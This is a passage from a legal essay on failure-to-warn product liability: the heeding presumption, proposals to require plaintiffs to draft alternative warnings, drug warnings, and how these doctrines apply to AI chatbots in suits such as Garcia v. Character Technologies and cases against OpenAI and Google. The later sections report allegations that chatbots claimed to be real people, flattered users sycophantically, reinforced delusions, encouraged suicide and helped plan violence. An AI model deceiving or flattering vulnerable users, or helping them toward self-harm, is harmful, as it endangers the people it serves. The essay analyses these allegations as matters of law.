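| Does not recognize it | Alabama, California, Michigan, Montana, Nevada, Virginia |
| No state court has expressly recognized it | Hawaii, Idaho, Nebraska, Wyoming |

Much of this research comes from lawyers who defend manufacturers. Bexis admits to "distaste" for the presumption, and he accuses federal judges of applying or predicting it in eleven states without proper authority from the state courts. The surveys also classify some states differently. The JD Supra survey lists Alaska as not recognizing the presumption, citing a 2000 federal appeals decision, but Bexis reads that decision as predicting that Alaska's supreme court would adopt it. The JD Supra survey lists Georgia among the states that reject the presumption,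 while Bexis considers the question open there.

New York is also hard to classify. The inference that helped Liriano reach a jury worked much like a heeding presumption, but in 2016 the state's highest court remarked that the burden of showing that the injured person would have heeded a warning "falls squarely on plaintiffs." The court did not need to decide the point because the defendant had not properly preserved it.

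A count of formal rules may understate how easily plaintiffs can prove causation. Geistfeld argued in 1997 that most courts presumed it, openly or in practice. In states without the presumption, the plaintiff could testify that she would have read and followed a proper warning, and the defendant took a considerable risk by challenging an injured person's testimony. A plaintiff can give this testimony only if she is alive and the court lets her speculate about what she would have done. In Rivera's case, the Nevada court described the only evidence that she would have heeded a more specific warning as speculative and probably inadmissible.

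### Should the plaintiff have to write the warning?

Twerski and Henderson called the law of warnings an "empty shell" in 1990 because a plaintiff could get to a jury just by asserting that a warning was inadequate. Their 1998 Restatement normally requires a plaintiff who challenges a design to identify a reasonable alternative design, but it has no equivalent rule for warnings. They later explained that requiring an "alternative" warning had seemed awkward because many products come with no warning at all, and that they had underestimated what was at stake. In 2015 they proposed requiring plaintiffs to identify a reasonable alternative warning.

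In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), Maryland's highest court reinstated a jury verdict for a plaintiff burned by cologne, though nobody had proposed any wording for a warning label. The plaintiff, a seventeen-year-old girl, and her friends were discussing whether a Christmas-tree-shaped candle was scented, and decided it wasn't. One of the friends said "Let's make it scented" and poured Tigress cologne onto the lit candle, a little below the flame. The cologne caught fire and burned the plaintiff's neck and breast. The court described the cost of a warning as little more than extra printing.

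Twerski and Henderson think the wording of a warning on the cologne would have mattered. Large red letters reading "FLAMMABLE" would have exaggerated the danger, since the vapor ignites only within a quarter of an inch of a flame. A small, accurate notice might have gone unread. A warning against smoking while applying cologne would not have covered candles.

The example is less damaging than they suggest. "Flammable: keep away from open flames" would be accurate, would fit on a bottle, and would probably satisfy their proposal, which requires only enough detail to signal a fire risk in some circumstances. The harder problem is that the friend holding the bottle was the one who needed to read the warning, and a bored teenager who picks up cologne to pour on a candle doesn't seem likely to study the label first, however well it is written.

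A case about a baggage tractor supports their proposal better. Jet exhaust lifted the tractor's hood, which struck Saladino as he sat in the tractor and left him quadriplegic. The tractor was missing parts that would have prevented the injury. He testified that he would have heeded a warning, and a jury awarded more than $48 million. The manufacturer argued on appeal that he should have offered expert evidence on the wording and placement of a warning. The Second Circuit disagreed in 2013, holding that jurors could understand the accident and the need for a warning without expert evidence. But placement could have decided the case, because a warning would not have helped Saladino if the proper place for it was a manual he had never opened.

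Some courts already require this kind of detail. In a case that a federal appeals court decided in 2005, the manufacturer of a fire blanket won without a trial after the blanket burned and the fire led to heavy damage to a generator. An insurer argued that it did not have to suggest a particular warning. The court disagreed and examined the warnings the insurer had suggested. One would have stated that the blanket was rated to 1,000 degrees. The insurer said this would have led the worker to ask his foreman, but it had no evidence of what the foreman would have told him. Another would have warned against catching concentrated spatter on a horizontal blanket, but there was no evidence that the fire began that way.

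Under the 2015 proposal, plaintiffs would not need a draft label when they file suit, but they would have to supply its text, size, location and form (words or picture) during discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. If they didn't, the judge could rule for the manufacturer before trial. Twerski and Henderson had earlier criticized the heeding presumption, but they accept a version of it alongside this requirement. They acknowledge that what a person would have done is guesswork, particularly if that person has died, so they would let courts presume that the proposed warning would have worked unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. They would not extend the presumption to general causation, which depends on science rather than on anyone's choices.

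This proposal seems fair to both sides for most injuries caused by machines and household products. A manufacturer can't show that a plaintiff would have ignored a warning if nobody has specified its wording or location. Drafting a label also costs a plaintiff much less than redesigning a tractor. The main danger is that judges will dismiss good claims over a phrase in the draft label, since the proposal leaves that to their discretion.

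### Risks that users cannot avoid

Unlike a label about gloves, which explains how to use a product safely, a warning about a drug's side effect often describes a risk that remains even if the drug is well made and taken correctly. The patient can avoid that risk only by not taking the drug, so presuming that she would have "heeded" the warning means presuming that she would have refused the drug. Bexis objects that most people plainly don't respond to warnings this way, since millions smoke and millions take medicines that carry the government's strongest warnings.

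Geistfeld thinks courts most need the presumption in these cases. Plaintiffs would rarely succeed if they had to prove, with credible evidence beyond their own self-serving testimony, that they would have turned the product down. Sellers would then seldom pay damages for hiding an unavoidable risk, so they would have too little reason to disclose it. For instructions about safe use, he considers the presumption helpful but not essential.

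Suppose an undisclosed side effect injures 1,000 buyers, and a proper warning would have persuaded 10% of all buyers to go without the product. If those buyers face the same risk as everyone else, the missing warning caused about 100 of the injuries. But without further evidence, each plaintiff has only a 10% chance of being one of the 100. A court that requires proof that causation is more likely than not would reject all 1,000 claims, and the seller would pay nothing. A court that applies the presumption, with no evidence to rebut it, would accept them all, and the seller would pay for about ten times as many injuries as the missing warning caused. Geistfeld worries about sellers paying too little, while Twerski and Henderson worry that sellers who expect to pay too much will print too many warnings.

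Rheingold and Feinglass (1997), in *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context*, reply that lawsuits rarely rest on a buyer's lost chance to refuse the product. Rheingold, a trial lawyer and adviser on the Restatement, had mostly handled warning cases about instructions for proper use. The injured person is often someone other than the buyer, such as a factory worker. This is one lawyer's experience, and it does not fit prescription drugs, where Bexis says most litigation concerns risks that arise whenever a patient takes the product.

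Courts, however, are often least willing to apply the presumption to drugs. Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer of a prescription drug or device generally fulfills its duty by adequately warning the doctor, who is supposed to weigh the risks for the patient. Causation then usually depends on what the doctor would have done with a better warning. Some courts presume only that the doctor would have considered the extra information, and manufacturers have often rebutted that presumption with the doctor's testimony. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that the Texas presumption does not apply to prescription products.

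A doctor's testimony that they would have prescribed the product anyway can defeat a patient's claim, even if the patient would have refused it. California's supreme court addressed this problem in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), which concerned a device for electroconvulsive therapy, a psychiatric treatment that passes an electric current through the brain. It held that even if a stronger warning would not have changed the doctor's recommendation, the patient can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on to her and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have declined the treatment.

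This test makes self-serving testimony less important, since a patient's claim that she would have refused is not enough. But it does not remove the difficulty Geistfeld raises, because a prudent person with a severe illness may accept a serious risk if the alternatives are worse. A manufacturer that conceals such a risk could therefore still escape liability to most of the patients it harms.

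## What changes when the product is software?

Section 2(c) applies only to products, and software companies often argue that they do not sell one. Section 19 of the 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible property, but services do not. An app is intangible, so a court has to decide whether it is more like tangible property or more like a service.

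### Is an app a product?

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character A.I. in April 2023. The app lets users talk with chatbots that play characters, and Sewell mostly chose ones based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a few months, spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with one of the characters, and died by suicide.

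His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. A judge at that stage assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish any of them.

Judge Conway applied Florida law, which follows Section 402A, and quoted Section 19 only in a footnote. She noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products. One court had rejected a product claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab the plaintiff's son. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, because the plaintiff blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea it expressed. Conway adopted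 this distinction and held that Character A.I. is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content.

Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. The law firm Morrison Foerster titled its account *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, presented the central issue in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) as whether the language model itself is a defective product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* is closest to the opinion in saying that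 the app is a product when the defect lies in its design. Conway decided that much, but she did not hold that the model's output is a product.

Her distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but the violence in a video game is also possible only because somebody designed the game that way. The human mannerisms she counted as design include typing "Uhm," which is also part of what the character expresses.

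If a court holds that software is not a product, the plaintiff may still have a negligence claim. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Kuhl held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them continue. Conway also allowed negligence claims, under a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it must take care to reduce it. Later plaintiffs have tended to plead failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence, as Adam Raine's parents did in the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*.

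Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for failure to warn, among other things.

### The warning claim in *Garcia*

The defendants argued that Garcia should have alleged that she monitored Sewell's use of technology, used parental controls, or routinely read software warnings. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who did not read the warning label, or who already knew of the risk, cannot show that a failure to warn caused the injury. But Judge Conway knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. It was enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app, and sought more help for him, if she had known of the dangers.

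The ruling is about a page long and does not address what an adequate warning would have contained or whether the risk was obvious. Mondaq reports that the case settled before the court reached the merits.

Garcia's claim depends on how a parent, rather than the user, would have responded to a warning. Her allegation is believable because she and Sewell's father had already found him a therapist and confiscated his phone. But Sewell got the phone back within a week, so a jury might have doubted that a warning in the last month would have saved him. A warning when he first downloaded the app, ten months earlier, would have had a better chance of doing so.

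### Warnings inside a conversation

A printed label gives every buyer the same words, but a chatbot can hold a warning until a conversation becomes dangerous, and the developer can word it differently for a child. This weakens the argument that more warnings distract people from the important ones. Suppose, in Geistfeld's model, that a warning is worth $10 to each user who needs it and that reading it takes 25 cents' worth of attention. If 1% of users need it, showing it to everyone is worth only 10 cents per user, less than the attention it takes. If the chatbot shows it only in conversations where 20% of users need it, it is worth $2 each time. The benefit would be smaller if the chatbot often picked the wrong conversations or if users learned to click past the message.

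Developers can also remove such warnings quickly. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that language models included a disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers to medical questions in 2022, but in under 1% in 2025. The newer answers may have been more accurate, so the decline doesn't prove that they were defective. But a plaintiff could use an older version's disclaimer to show that a warning was practicable.

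A chatbot's own messages can weaken a warning. Garcia alleged that many characters, when asked, "insist that they are real people." Such messages would contradict a notice elsewhere on the screen that the characters are artificial. A small notice might well fail Utah's requirement that a warning catch the user's attention.

An app that can recognize a dangerous conversation could do more than warn. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations, direct users to safety resources and flag messages for human review, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that the company already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If they are right, comment l makes it much harder to rely on a warning alone as a defense, because a seller must generally design out a risk when it reasonably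 can.

A company can change software without retooling a factory, which a stronger tire bead might require. But age checks require time and personal information from adults, and many users presumably want a character that seems human. A filter that stops conversations about suicide might also cut off someone writing a novel or looking for help. A plaintiff therefore still needs to identify a particular change and show that it was reasonable.

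### Updates and the time of sale

Under Section 2(c), courts judge a warning as of the time of sale, which is easy to identify for a meat grinder but less clear for an app. Sewell downloaded the app for free, later subscribed for $9.99 a month, and kept using it while the company continued to operate it. A court could treat the download, each payment or each new version as the relevant sale.

Whether an update counts as a new sale matters if the update makes a product more dangerous. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* covers a suit by parents who allege that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use, while a later model, GPT-4o, gave their son more direct guidance. If the update counts as a new sale, Section 2(c) applies to the risks OpenAI knew or should have known about on the day of the update. If it doesn't, the parents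 would have to rely on the post-sale duty to warn.

Section 10 of the Restatement imposes that duty when a reasonable seller would warn after the sale. Four conditions must hold:

- The product is seriously risky, and the seller is aware of this or ought to be.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- The seller can communicate a warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
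- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

While Hobart would have had to trace a grinder that had changed hands, a company whose users log in to an account can reach them all by the next morning. Disputes about software should therefore mostly concern what the company knew and how serious the risk was. But this continuing contact also supports the argument that the company provides a service, because the more a developer monitors and changes its app, the less the app resembles something a customer bought and took home.

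### What the developer could foresee

Under comment m, sellers need to warn only of knowable risks. In asbestos cases, the parties argued over what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. Software companies test their products before release and may keep records of how people use them, so a plaintiff can look for direct evidence that the company knew of the risk.

Garcia relied on this kind of evidence. She alleged that in 2021 Google refused to let the founders release an earlier language model, LaMDA, to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Seven suits against OpenAI similarly allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic," meaning too ready to flatter and agree (Fortune, 2025). In one of them, Zane Shamblin's family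 alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT's humanlike design hid its limitations and encouraged people to substitute it for human support (McGuireWoods, 2025).

Foreseeability is harder to judge when a product has no fixed use. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, discussed philosophy with ChatGPT before he died. Habib said the conversations led Mathias to believe that a person with his character was bound to suffer. No developer could have predicted those exact conversations, but negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. A developer that knows distressed teenagers confide in its chatbot can foresee that some may come to harm.

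The same facts affect whether the risk was too obvious to require a warning. Under the 1998 comment j, that depends on what foreseeable users should know. Until August 2024, Character A.I. was rated suitable for children 12 and up, so 12-year-olds were foreseeable users. Most adults know that a chatbot playing a queen is not a person, but Garcia alleged that Sewell lacked the maturity to understand this. Developers may have a better argument about adults injured more recently, after years of news coverage, but an adult can know that a chatbot is artificial without knowing that long conversations with it might worsen a delusion.

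### Chat logs as evidence

Juries in warning cases often have to guess whether someone would have read a label. A chatbot's records may show that a warning appeared, what the user typed next, and how often he had ignored earlier warnings. A manufacturer could use them to rebut the heeding presumption, much as Technical Chemical used Jacobs's admissions that he had not read the label.

The same records can help a plaintiff. A log showing that a user stopped for the night whenever a crisis message appeared is better evidence that he would have heeded a warning than a relative's testimony. If thousands of users dismissed the message within a second, the warning may have been inadequate. Logs are much less useful to a jury in a case like Garcia's, where the warning would have been for a parent who never saw the chats.

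### When one company builds on another's model

Many apps run on a language model developed by another company. The model's developer may know more about its faults, while the app's maker knows who the users are. Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component. Under Section 5 of the Restatement, which Florida courts have followed, a component maker is liable if a defect in the component itself caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration caused the defect that did the harm.

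Judge Conway allowed this claim too. She reasoned that Google would not be a component maker merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to a model that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the founders first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google later supplied computing services that the app could not have existed without.

Comment i's factors for warning through an intermediary also apply to software. In some cases, a developer that gives an app maker its test results could reasonably rely on the app maker to warn users. Such reliance would have been hard to justify in *Garcia*. The app maker's founders had worked on LaMDA at Google, so a warning might have added little to what they knew, and the plaintiff alleged that they left to avoid Google's safety rules.

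### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants' broadest argument in *Garcia* was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the chatbot produces. Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output is speech. The company compared its chatbots to video games and social media feeds, which have First Amendment protection, but Conway wanted an explanation of how they are alike. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett questioned whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI tool.

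The free-speech group FIRE, on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis "cursory" and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force because Conway largely faulted the defendants for not developing their comparisons, so a company that explains them better might win. Eric Goldman, a law professor, also suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

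Warning claims seem less vulnerable to this objection than claims about what a character should not have said, because a developer can add a warning without changing the output. But the law would still be compelling the company to speak, and a judge might hesitate to require a label if the only danger came from the ideas in the output.

Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In an *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*, a federal court dismissed claims against TikTok and YouTube after the companies cited Section 230, the First Amendment and defects in the claims. Judge Kuhl, by contrast, allowed negligence claims against social media companies to proceed despite Section 230 and First Amendment objections.

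The statute fits chatbots less well than social media because the developer's own model generates the answers. User-made characters complicate this, since a user supplies their names and descriptions. Garcia alleged that even those characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. A plaintiff can also argue that a missing warning is the company's own omission, whoever wrote the harmful words.

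### The cases against OpenAI and other companies

California could produce the next important ruling. In February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also known as JCCP 5431, according to *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) in the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a software-based service rather than a product, according to *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), also in the National Law Review. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that courts have typically taken that view of software. Google made a related argument in May 2026, in a suit by a father whose son died by suicide. It argued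 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

The San Francisco cases were still undecided at the start of December 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge has let a separate suit against OpenAI continue. The judge considered only whether the case overlapped too much with one in state court and did not assess the warning claim.

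Social media cases have gone further. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and had failed to warn, in a suit by a young woman who had used their apps heavily since childhood. The verdict sets no precedent, but it suggests that jurors can apply ordinary warning questions to an app. In the fall, the companies and teenage plaintiffs in other cases were arguing over evidence for the next round of test trials, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

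*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that many of their allegations resemble the states' earlier claims against Meta, which settled in August. In November, a 13-year-old girl sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, which she had used on a school laptop. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) lists a failure-to-warn claim and a claim under California's new companion chatbot law. She alleges that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide without any alert to her school or parents.

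### Warning other people about a dangerous user

Section 2(c) requires warnings about a product's risks, whereas an alert to a girl's parents about her conversations concerns a particular person. American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from someone else's conduct unless there is a special relationship. The best-known exception is a 1976 California decision requiring therapists to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens.

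A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI denies that it could have foreseen his plans or that it owed anyone a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also raised a free-speech defense, and she argues that the First Amendment does not shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

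A better warning would probably not have helped her husband. The Utah court could accept that a boat maker might sometimes warn a passenger through the driver, because a driver usually wants his passengers to be safe. A gunman has no reason to pass a warning on to his victims, who may never have used the app.

A stalking victim suing OpenAI as Jane Doe has stronger evidence that the company knew of the danger. She says she reported her stalker to OpenAI, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her complaint, Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a failure-to-warn claim but begins with negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. That theory fits her allegations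 better because she already knew the man was dangerous and wanted OpenAI to cut off his access.
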